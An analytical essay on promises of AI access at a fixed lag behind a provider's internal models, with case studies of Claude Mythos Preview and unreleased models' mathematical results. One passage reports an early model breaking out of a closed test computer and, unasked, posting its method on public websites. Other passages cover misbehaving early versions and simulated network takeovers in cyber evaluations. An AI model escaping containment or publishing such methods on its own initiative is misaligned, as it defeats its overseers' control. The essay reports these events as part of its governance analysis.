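# Promising AI access at a fixed lag behind a provider's secret internal models

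## What a lag guarantee promises and what the recipient must know to check it

In a lag guarantee, one state, the recipient, agrees not to develop frontier AI itself, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. In return, a provider promises the recipient access to each new frontier model, or to one equally capable, within a fixed time after a reference date. The parties choose which event sets that date.

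"Provider" covers two actors with different powers. The company that builds the models knows which ones it has and when it began using them. The government that makes the promise on the company's behalf controls exports, but may know much less about the company's models. Either can break the promise alone.

Such a promise is hard to check because AI companies use models internally before announcing them, sometimes for months. A recipient that doesn't know a model exists can't tell how long it has been waiting for access.

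### Why a state might take the bargain

Few states could build frontier models alone. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) estimate that the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. They project that by 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion, on a computing cluster costing $20.6 billion. A state without its own models must either buy access from a frontier state, which may restrict the service or hold back the best capabilities, or go without and fall behind.

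They propose that such states pool their resources and build their own models. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argued instead that middle powers (countries with money and technical strength but no frontier developer) should import AI under government-backed framework agreements, because they have no realistic chance of catching up. Leicht has since told the interviewer Tom Reed that allied democracies should build their own frontier models, at a cost of around $500 billion over four years.

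The disagreement affects how firm a guarantee the allies should want. If they have no hope of catching up, they give up very little by promising not to try. If they could catch up by spending $500 billion, they give up a real alternative. That alternative also weakens while the promise holds, because researchers move abroad and chips go out of date. In that case, the allies should want a much firmer guarantee in return.

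Providers have their own reasons to share access. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes how a leading state could draw others into international agreements by tying access to compliance with safety rules. A leader with fewer competitors can also spend longer on safety work. But the paper warns that powerful states could use shared benefits to coerce weaker ones, and a recipient that has stopped its own development is an obvious target.

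### The proposals that come closest

A lag can be measured in model generations instead of days. For example, the United States could offer partners models one to three generations behind its best, over a monitored connection that it can cut at any time. It would decide separately how much to tell them about how the shared model relates to the ones it keeps. A recipient promised a model "two generations behind" might therefore receive it but have no way to check how many generations behind it is.

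In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would share the cost of frontier training. Users in member states could send requests to the finished model over a central connection, or licensed bodies in each country could hold the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work) and run it locally. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the transfers.

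Belfield expects the United States to have first access and the largest benefit, as in the Joint Strike Fighter programme, where allies have limited access to a jointly developed aircraft, but the description of this order gives no number of days. Members of a joint project have to tell each other when a training run will happen and how much computing power it will use. This would help a recipient a good deal, because a secret run would be harder to hide than in a purely national project. The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada handed over research and scientists, but the United States denied them the bomb after the war.

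The research group Forethought proposes that middle powers ask for what amounts to a lag of zero. They would supply chips, data centres and diplomatic support, and would not attempt frontier development themselves. In return, they would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. Forethought worries that the United States might withdraw this access once it had superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and no longer needed allies, so it suggests that allies hold kill switches over American data centres to use if that happens. This remedy is extreme, and allies would still have no reason to use it if they did not know that a better model existed.

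How useful a lag guarantee is depends on the state of the technology. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, a Carnegie Endowment study by Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil (2026), singles out two variables: how fast the frontier moves, and the "frontier premium", or how far the best systems outperform free or inexpensive substitutes such as open-source models. Where progress is fast and the premium is large, which the study calls "Chokepoint World", the United States has both the incentive and the means to restrict its best systems. Allies may then lobby for tiered access, particularly for their government agencies. The study suggests that some of them seek a position in the AI supply chain that would make Washington reluctant to cut them off. These states want continued access, and a lag guarantee would also specify when they get it.

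The guarantee may be worth nothing if the promised models are little better than free ones. Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. A state promised models 180 days after their public release would do better to download the free alternative after about 120 days. The promise becomes valuable if open-weight developers stop publishing their best models, or if a company never releases the promised model publicly. The bargain could itself cause open-weight developers to stop publishing, if the states that give up frontier development include those whose companies now publish the weights.

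### What exists today

No agreement in force appears to promise any state a model within a fixed time. The G7 came closest at its summit in Evian in June 2026, where leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models. Diplomats quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* said these partners might be countries or companies. According to B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026), the leaders then issued a joint statement promising closer cooperation on AI's risks and opportunities. The declaration that the United States and nine partners signed in November under the Pax Silica initiative concerns supply chain security and sets up five working groups, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*.

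That same June, a US government order interrupted access to two new models. Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. On 12 June, the Trump administration barred all non-US nationals from both, including foreign employees of American companies and cyber defenders from partner countries (Chatham House, *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026). Anthropic responded by switching the models off for everyone. The Commerce Department lifted the ban on 30 June. It kept the power to withdraw foreign access again when it sees fit, according to an Axios report carried in Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Washington even decides which NATO members may use the most cyber-capable models, according to Stanciuc's *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (2026).

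In the first five months of 2026, European customers got publicly released models with essentially no lag, but they had no guarantee of this. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* found no case in that period of a company delaying or withholding a publicly released model in either market, though it did find several models that companies had released only to selected organisations. A state that negotiates for a lag behind public release therefore mostly has that access already, but it would gain a promise that the access will continue.

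### Two frontiers and three facts

The public frontier is the most capable model that outside customers can use. The internal frontier is the most capable model a provider has, released or not. A provider offering a guarantee must specify which frontier the lag is measured from and how to classify models that only some outside customers can use. For example, Mythos went to chosen organisations, while Fable, a more limited version, went on general sale. Without a rule for such cases, a provider could call Mythos public or private, whichever suited the provider.

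Internal deployment is a company's own use of a model, for example to write code or do AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models as those that carry out "privileged tasks" within a lab, and finds that policymakers and the public can't see enough to measure or govern the risks. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that critics have called internal deployment a blind spot in many earlier governance proposals. These writers are mostly concerned with safety, but a recipient also can't see which models a provider uses internally, and its contract depends on that information.

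To check a lag guarantee, the recipient needs to know three facts about each model:

- that it exists;
- what it can do;
- when the provider first used it.

The recipient must first know that a model exists, since nobody can claim a model they have not heard of. The recipient must also know what the provider's internal model can do, in order to check that the model it eventually receives is as capable. This is the hardest fact to establish, because the provider itself may be unsure. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that the public learns what released models can do around the time of release, but that it is unclear whether companies assess internal models in the same way.

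The date of first use matters because that is when the provider starts to benefit. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment, because a company that uses its best system to speed up AI research is already shaping what it can sell later and when. Using a model for research for six months may be worth far more than using one to answer customers' questions for the same period.

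### The arithmetic

Call the promised lag *L*. Call the hidden period *h*: the time between a model's first internal use and the day the recipient learns that it exists. If the clock starts at announcement, the model is due *L* days after an event that itself came *h* days after first use. So:

true lag = *L* + *h*

Suppose a provider's engineers start working with a new model on day 0, and the provider announces it on day 45. The guarantee allows 180 days from announcement, so the recipient gets the model on day 225. The provider has kept its promise, but the actual lag is 225 days, a quarter longer than the promised 180.

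The reference date matters more when the promised lag is shorter. With *L* = 30 and the same 45 hidden days, the true lag is 75 days, two and a half times what the recipient thought it had negotiated.

The table adds two more invented dates to the same example. Training ends 30 days before first use, and public release comes 30 days after the announcement.

| Reference date | Day it falls on | Day the model is due (*L* = 180) | Who can see the date |
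|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | −30 | 150 | The company |
| First internal use | 0 | 180 | The company |
| Announcement | 45 | 225 | Everyone |
| Public release | 75 | 255 | Everyone |

The recipient cannot see the dates that suit it. The end of training is also ambiguous, because companies keep working on a model after the main run, and a lawyer could argue for several different days. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4, the long first stage of training, about seven months before releasing it, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. OpenAI reported spending six of those months on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration.

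Models have been kept hidden for much longer than 45 days. According to Redwood Research, OpenAI kept o1, which was much better than its predecessors in some areas, secret for ten months. If a 180-day guarantee had run from the announcement, a recipient would have received o1 about sixteen months after OpenAI had it. Redwood Research also thought that such gaps had since shrunk because competition pushes companies to release quickly. That seems right for models that companies mainly want to sell, but it is a less safe assumption when a model is mainly valuable for building the next one.

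The recipient cares about the difference in capability, and days are only a proxy for it. Epoch AI's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That implies the frontier advances roughly 2 points a month. At that pace, a 180-day lag puts the recipient about 12 points behind, and the 45 hidden days add 3 more. If AI speeds up AI research, the same number of days will cover a wider gap, and a lag that looked tolerable at signing may become intolerable.

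Now suppose the provider starts using a successor on day 120 and never announces it. On day 225 the recipient gets the older model, as promised. On day 500 the recipient still has that model, which is now 500 days old. The provider has missed no deadline, because the lag period for the successor never began. In the formula, *h* keeps growing. Had the parties chosen first use as the reference date, the successor would have been due on day 300 and the provider would have been in breach from then on, but the recipient still would not know about the breach.

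### How a provider can stretch the lag

The simplest way for a provider to gain time without openly breaking the agreement is to announce late. The provider controls the date and can nearly always find a reason for another few weeks of testing.

If the guarantee covers models in use, a provider may also claim that a model is unfinished, describing one its engineers rely on every day as a test version or research prototype. Domestic regulation already has this problem. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* finds that current rules blur the boundary between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment", so systems in operational use can escape obligations entirely. An international agreement that used the same terms would probably have the same loophole.

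The most damaging option is to keep the best model internal permanently and share a weaker related model. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only a fifth expected public deployment. One participant described the likely mechanism, in which the company trains a large base model, never releases it, and uses it to train the cheaper models that it sells. The group was small and its members were forecasting, but a company has an obvious commercial reason to behave this way. The recipient, like customers, would see a steady run of new products, and it would receive each one on time. A lag guarantee alone does not address this problem directly, but a limit on how far internal models may be ahead of public ones would.

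The provider can also degrade what it delivers. Leicht warns that exporters might stop supplying the full-powered version, or throttle supply and blame a shortage of computing power. The recipient would then have the promised model on time but be unable to make full use of it.

### Why a provider might keep a model secret in good faith

Some of this delay would have an honest reason, which makes the dishonest part harder to spot. Theft is a serious risk, and each additional government with access gives thieves another place to steal from. In 2024 Belfield judged that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. At that level, a company could probably stop criminal syndicates or disloyal insiders. Stopping a capable foreign state would be harder still.

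Companies also worry about competitors, who can train their own models on a stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Keeping the best model in-house denies competitors those outputs. Cybersecurity experts quoted by The Jerusalem Post feared that Mythos, which is good at finding flaws in computer code, could greatly intensify attacks on banks. The risk of such misuse gives a company good reason to let defenders use the model first.

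These are strong reasons for withholding a model's weights and restricting its use. They are weaker reasons for refusing to tell a treaty partner, under seal, that a model exists and when it went into service, since the partner couldn't distil the model from those facts. Disclosure still carries some risk. If news got out that a rival had crossed some threshold, everyone else would learn that it can be crossed, and spies would learn where to look. A provider could cite that risk in good faith or to gain another 45 days, and the recipient would hear the same explanation either way.

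## How long Claude Mythos Preview was in use before outsiders knew

Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Anthropic's Mythos 5, was in use for 30 days before outsiders knew, compared with the 45 days assumed in the example above. It would have been 42 days if a journalist had not found out before the announcement. Anthropic's staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the model's *System Card* (2026), which reports test results and safety findings. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April in *Project Glasswing* (2026). Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues give the same six weeks as a minimum in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

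The last column of the table shows when a recipient could claim the model under a 180-day guarantee that started on each date.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first internal use | Access due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic opens an early version to its staff | 0 | 23 August |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the model after a leak | 30 | 22 September |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and gives selected organisations access | 42 | 4 October |
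| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 | 29 November |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a comparable model, to the public | 105 | 6 December |

The table has no row for the end of training because Anthropic has given no clear date for it. In the invented example, training ended a month before anyone used the model, but Anthropic kept training Mythos Preview while its staff were using it, and changed the training several times after early versions misbehaved. A leaked draft said that training was complete by 26 March, but the draft was written for a later launch and may have described training as complete before it was. If the draft was right, training ended up to 30 days after first use. A recipient that had insisted on counting the lag from the end of training, thinking it the earliest date on offer, would have waited longer for access than if it had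 chosen first use.

### Before the leak

On 24 February, Anthropic had made no public statement about Claude Mythos Preview. It published a risk report that month, but the most capable model discussed in it was Claude Opus 4.6. A foreign official who read the report carefully would probably have concluded that Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's best model.

Even "first internal use" needs a definition. Anthropic used to let staff use a new version as soon as training tests suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview it added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could use the model while reviewers ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. So some employees had the model a day before the official date. One day hardly matters, but another company could let a "small testing group" do valuable work with a model for months and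 still claim that internal deployment had not begun.

Anthropic did not fully know what the model could do, either. The review missed the most worrying behaviour, which became apparent only when staff used the model for long tasks on real systems. In an honest declaration on 24 February, Anthropic could have correctly reported the model's existence and date, but within weeks it would have had to correct its description of the model's abilities.

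A few signs of the model reached outsiders. Anthropic shared early versions with some external pilot users, any of whom could have told a government if their terms allowed it. In one test, a researcher's simulated user told an early version to break out of a closed computer and send the researcher a message. The model did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Software maintainers also received reports of flaws the model had found, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. An intelligence service that noticed any of this might have suspected a new tool, but it would have struggled to identify the model, let alone work out when its use began.

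### The leak

The public first learned of the model because of a badly configured website. On 26 March, Nolan (2026) reported in the Fortune article *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files publicly searchable, including a draft blog post about the model. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed, called it the most capable it had built, and said early-access customers were testing it.

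A foreign government now knew that the model existed and had a rough idea of its ability, since the draft described "dramatically higher scores" than Opus 4.6 in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. It still did not know when the model was first used. The draft also called what seems to be one model both Mythos and Capybara, which would make a guarantee that lists models by name hard to apply.

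The leak told outsiders about the model 12 days earlier than they would otherwise have heard. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic was evidently preparing a launch. A company that never intends to announce a model has no reason to write a launch page, so it has less to leak by accident. This episode therefore gives recipients little assurance that they would learn about a model the provider meant to keep secret.

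### The announcement

On 7 April Anthropic published a long list of test results and the date when staff began using the model, both missing from the leak. The date appears in one sentence of the system card. Without that sentence, outsiders would have known only that employees had been trying the model for some weeks.

Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model that it was not putting on general sale. Although it waited 42 days, the company judged that it could publicly disclose what the model could do and when its staff got it, while keeping the model itself from nearly everyone. A provider that refuses to give a treaty partner the same facts confidentially would have to explain why its own case is different.

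Governments soon had a source on the model other than Anthropic. The British government's AI Security Institute had tested it, and the results were public by 14 April, when Willison (2026) discussed them in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to take over a simulated company network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. On average it completed 22 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. These results confirmed Anthropic's description of the model, but only for cybersecurity.

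Most other governments had to rely on such documents. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, was talking to Anthropic but could not test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Even within the American government, only some agencies had access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 21 April that the National Security Agency was using the model and the Commerce Department was reportedly testing it, while CISA, which helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattack, had been briefed but had no access. If the American government makes the promise, the officials responsible for keeping it may not have seen the model themselves.

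### Neither internal nor public

Between 7 April and 9 June, Mythos Preview was publicly known but not publicly available. Anthropic offered it through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

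Anthropic called the model "unreleased" but offered it to participants through the main American cloud services, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Because outside customers could pay to use it, the model would count as the public frontier under a literal reading of the term. But a state with no participating organisation had no more access to it than to an internal model.

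If a guarantee's lag period starts with the first outside user, it started for Mythos Preview on an unpublished date before 26 March, and the recipient needs the customer list to check that date. If the period starts with general release, it never started, because Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. A recipient would do better to name the starting event precisely, for example the first use by anyone outside the company, paid or unpaid.

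Glasswing partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, whereas Anthropic's own staff used it widely for other work, including coding. A recipient that got the model on the partners' terms would have had it on time for cybersecurity but would still have been waiting to use it for anything else.

The programme widened slowly, and the US government influenced the pace. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the White House had urged Anthropic not to broaden access, on national security grounds. On 1 June, 97 days after Anthropic's staff got access, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would be the first EU agency to get it. The next day, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company added about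 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, after what it described as close collaboration with the US government among others. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

A state might have a bank or a power company in the programme but no access of its own. The provider would be tempted to count this as delivery, so the contract should specify who must receive the model and whether they may use it on the government's behalf.

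### When the public got something comparable

Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 105 days after the first internal use of Mythos Preview. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes as "comparable to, or somewhat stronger than" Mythos Preview in most cases. If that is right, a 180-day guarantee would have added nothing, because anyone could buy a model equal to Mythos Preview 75 days before the earliest date in the table's last column, at least until the American export directive interrupted access three days after Fable 5's release.

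But the public version, Fable 5, doesn't answer every request. Separate AI systems screen requests, and when they detect certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this to happen in fewer than 5% of sessions, so for most work the two versions perform about equally. On hacking tasks, though, Fable 5 does about as well as Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models. A provider that had promised "the model or its equal" would cite the sessions that Fable 5 does answer, but a ministry that signed up to find flaws in its power grid's software would object that the weaker model was answering the requests it cared about most.

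In the autumn, users still had to apply for access for cybersecurity work. On 6 October, 224 days after first internal use, Anthropic opened a larger programme with three levels of access for qualifying security professionals. If the guarantee had promised the model's full hacking ability and had run from first internal use, Anthropic would have been in breach since 23 August to any recipient it had not given access.

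Anthropic had estimated that other companies would take 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber abilities, but OpenAI took less time. On 30 April, 23 days after the announcement, the AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same simulated network attack in 2 of 10 runs. OpenAI also put strict limits on the public version, but Axios reported that the company was helping American allies sign up for a less restricted one. A state outside Glasswing could have got most of what it wanted from OpenAI while it waited for Anthropic. This is a good argument for negotiating with several providers, but doing so gives less protection than it seems to, because both companies are American and the US government can restrict them together.

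Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview under the same name. It took over the simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 it completed a second simulation that no earlier model had completed. A recipient given the April version in August would have a model with the right name, but Anthropic would have had a better one for at least three months. A guarantee has to specify which version it covers and whether it includes later improvements.

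### What the choice of date is worth

With a 180-day guarantee, this one model would be due on 23 August if the lag is counted from first use, or on 6 December if it is counted from the release of Fable 5. With a 30-day guarantee, it would have been due on 26 March, the day of the leak, or on 9 July. The 105-day difference between the two starting points would then be longer than the promised lag.

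These lags can be roughly converted into differences in ability. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a frontier model can complete cyber tasks about 2.4 times as long as a model 180 days older can. If the clock starts at the announcement, the real lag is 222 days and the ratio is 2.9; if it starts at public release, the lag is 285 days and the ratio is about 4. The true gaps may have been wider, since the institute found that both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend.

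### GPT-4 and two forecasts from 2025

GPT-4 appears to have stayed internal for much longer than Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI released it in March 2023, about seven months after pretraining ended. A 180-day guarantee counted from the end of pretraining would have come due about a month before OpenAI's customers got the model. Counted from release, it would have come due in September 2023.

GPT-4's seven months and Mythos Preview's 42 days can't be compared directly because they measure different periods. The GPT-4 figure runs from the end of pretraining to general release, while the Mythos Preview figure runs from first internal use to the announcement of a model that most people couldn't have. Mythos Preview must have finished pretraining before 24 February, and the public waited until 9 June for anything comparable. Measured in the same way as GPT-4's, the wait was therefore longer than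 three and a half months. It may still have been shorter than GPT-4's, but we can't tell by how much from the published dates.

Two publications from 2025 had said that such periods were normal and might grow. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay AI Frontiers published that August, stated that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each spend months inside the company before release. It predicted that the gap between internal and public models would widen as AI became more useful for research, because a company has little reason to sell its competitors a tool that is speeding up its own work. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which the safety organisation Apollo Research published in April, said that a growing number of systems would likely be used only internally, possibly for their whole service life, but acknowledged that outsiders knew little about current practice.

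If "release" means public release, Mythos Preview supports the first claim, since "months" is then about right. But outside customers were testing the model within 30 days, so it isn't an example of a company keeping its best model entirely to itself. Anthropic said it restricted the model because it feared cyberattacks, whereas the essay predicted that the reason would be fear of competitors.

Fable 5 comes closer to the forecast. Its screening also covers work on building frontier AI, such as designing the systems that train large models, and those requests go to the older model. Anthropic says this is to avoid speeding up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. Its own staff can still use the full model for AI research, but its customers can't. A recipient that has promised not to do frontier development loses little directly from this. But the provider can use the full model to build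 the next one, so its lead may grow even if it delivers every model on time.

Apollo's stronger prediction, that companies will never release some of the models they use internally, is much harder to check, because a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't announce it or say when its staff began using it. The dates for Mythos Preview are public because Anthropic chose to disclose both.

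## What can be inferred from the published work of unreleased models

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published solutions to famous mathematical problems. They had found several of these solutions with models that nobody outside the companies could use. If such a proof is correct and the company says that an unreleased model found it, a foreign government can infer that the model existed by the day of publication and was good enough at mathematics to find the proof.

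A recipient would need more than a published proof to enforce a lag guarantee. The recipient can't tell from the proof when the company first used the model, how far the model's ability exceeds what the proof required, or how good it is at anything other than mathematics. Companies sometimes volunteer some of this information, but they decide each time how much to disclose.

### OpenAI's results in September and October

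On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) credits an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". OpenAI was already selling Astra. It had been training the internal model since 28 August and set it to work on the prize problems on 1 September. Thousands of copies of the model, working together and using tools such as code execution, had a solution by 5 September.

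If those dates are right, OpenAI announced the model at most 11 days after first using it. Anthropic took 42 days to announce Mythos Preview, though a leak had exposed that model after 30 days. But four days, from 28 August to 1 September, is very little time to train a frontier model, so 28 August was probably when OpenAI began a late stage of training on a model it already had. If employees were using that earlier model, a recipient could argue that first use came before 28 August, and OpenAI could reply that it was a different model. OpenAI also moved its agents to a further-trained version partway through the effort, which would add another date that the parties could dispute.

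A month later, OpenAI published far more mathematics, with much less information about the model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, dated 6 October, attributes the results to "an internal frontier model" without naming or dating it or comparing it with any product. That phrase links to the Navier–Stokes announcement, so this was probably the same model or a later version of it. OpenAI said it was working to release the model but didn't say when.

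OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 sets of related results, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). OpenAI had checked them to different degrees and warned that some might contain errors. For many, it included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A recipient assessing the model's ability should count only the results that have passed such a check, because a wrong proof doesn't show that the model can solve the problem.

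Under a 180-day guarantee that runs from first internal use, a recipient with only the October page could show that the model was due by 4 April 2027. If it is the September model, it was due by 28 February, five weeks earlier. OpenAI could have hidden the evidence for the earlier date by leaving out a paragraph.

### Anthropic's results in November and December

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean code, and two bodies that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

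The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the results and the least useful to a recipient. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) quotes Alpöge's statement, which credits "Claude", the name of Anthropic's whole family of models. Press reports named no version, so the proof may have come from a secret model or from one on general sale. Alpöge had already used Claude Fable 5, which was on general sale, to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. A government that treated every famous result as a sign of a hidden model would have been wrong about the Jacobian result.

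The announcement date doesn't help either. Alpöge found the proof late on Sunday 15 November and messaged Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to ask about announcing it, according to Newsday's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The announcement came that Friday, a day after Anthropic's stock market debut. Alpöge still called the timing "horrible" but couldn't bear to wait longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026). The short delay of five days had nothing to do with the model, and a more patient employee could have waited months.

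On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller part of that space into itself, and the paper gives a counterexample. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026), an internal model found the argument and computer proof checkers accepted it. In this case, a recipient learns that an internal model was in use by 2 December.

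But an internal model may be no better than a released one. Anthropic also used an internal model to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, which meant rewriting a known proof so that a computer could check it. Anthropic described that model as "roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1". Without that comparison, outsiders might have taken the result as evidence of a large secret lead. Companies run many experimental models, and a recipient who demanded access to all of them would mostly receive models no better than those it already had.

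### What a proof establishes

The date a model's work is published is the latest date the model could have been created, and details in the accompanying story sometimes move that limit earlier. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had beaten a long-standing record on a geometry problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* mentions that the team had given the model the problem two weeks before, so the model was at least two weeks old when the public heard of it. It may have been much older, since nothing suggests that this problem was its first task.

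A proof is good evidence of minimum ability because outsiders can check it without trusting the company, but they can't check who or what produced it. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that, in Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof, he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the process. The proof therefore sets a minimum for what an expert mathematician and a model can do together over some months, and the model alone may be capable of much less.

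OpenAI's agents had less mathematical guidance, but there is some doubt about what the model had learned from others. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related equations and had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw that work before its publication. It couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also pointed out that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. If the model did benefit from such data, it needed less ability of its own to find the solution.

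A published proof doesn't show the upper limit of what a company's models can do. The model that proved the theorem might be able to prove much harder ones, and the company might have a still better model that it used for something else. Skill in mathematics also doesn't carry over reliably to other work. Mathematics suits AI models unusually well because a computer can check the answers, so a company can train on them automatically. A ministry that wants help with drug approvals or with defending its networks can't assume that a model six months ahead in mathematics is also six months ahead in those fields. Its lead there might be smaller or larger.

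### Turning a result into a lead in months

Suppose that public models score 100 on an index of ability and gain one point a month. A provider then publishes a result that only a model scoring at least 106 could have found. If the trend continues, public models will reach 106 in six months, so the provider has a lead of six months or more. In general, where *R* is the score the result requires, *P* the score of the best public model and *g* the monthly gain:

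lead ≥ (*R* − *P*) / *g*

This lead is a difference in ability converted into time, not the age of the model. The formula gives six months whether the provider in the example started using its model last week or a year ago. By OpenAI's account, its September model was only days old when it was already significantly better than anything on sale. A recipient therefore can't use a six-month lead as proof that the provider has been hiding a model for six months.

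The estimated lead also depends heavily on how fast public models improve. If they gain two points a month, the same result implies a lead of only three months. The estimate is too low if the provider waited two months to publish the result. In that case, public models were at 98 when the provider's model found the proof, so the lead was eight months then, and the provider has presumably improved its models since.

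The hardest number to find is *R*, the score that a theorem requires, because nobody can look it up. The natural way to estimate it is to try models of different strengths on similar problems, see how often each succeeds, and extrapolate. But for a problem that every public model has failed to solve, the data show only that *R* is above 100, and even that is safe only if people tried the models properly. Before July, an analyst might have said that no public model could settle the Jacobian conjecture, when perhaps nobody had yet asked one in the right way.

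### More computing or a better model

A company can also get a harder result from the same model by running more copies of it for longer. The formula then needs another term, *c*, for the points that the extra computing contributes:

lead ≥ (*R* − *P* − *c*) / *g*

Suppose that each tenfold increase in computing adds two points. A provider that uses ten times the usual amount gains two points, and the implied lead falls from six months to four. A provider that uses a thousand times the usual amount gains six points, and the implied lead disappears, so the provider could have found the result with a model no better than the public one.

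A factor of a thousand is quite realistic. The table compares the computing used for six of the year's results. Most of the figures come from the companies. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) provides the figures for an August result on the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the Riemann hypothesis. Willison (2026) provides those for ten results that OpenAI published around the start of August.

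| Result | Model | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations (OpenAI, September) | Internal, "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra" | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours; 130 billion output tokens |
| Euler equations, a related fluid problem (OpenAI, September) | The same | Nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours |
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem (Anthropic) | Internal, comparable to Fable 5.1 | Just under two weeks; 6 billion output tokens |
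| Riemann zeta function (Anthropic, August) | "Unreleased research version of Claude" | About 60 agents for a day and a half; 31 million output tokens |
| Ten open problems (OpenAI, August) | Internal version of GPT-6 Astra | Under $2,000 per problem at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices |
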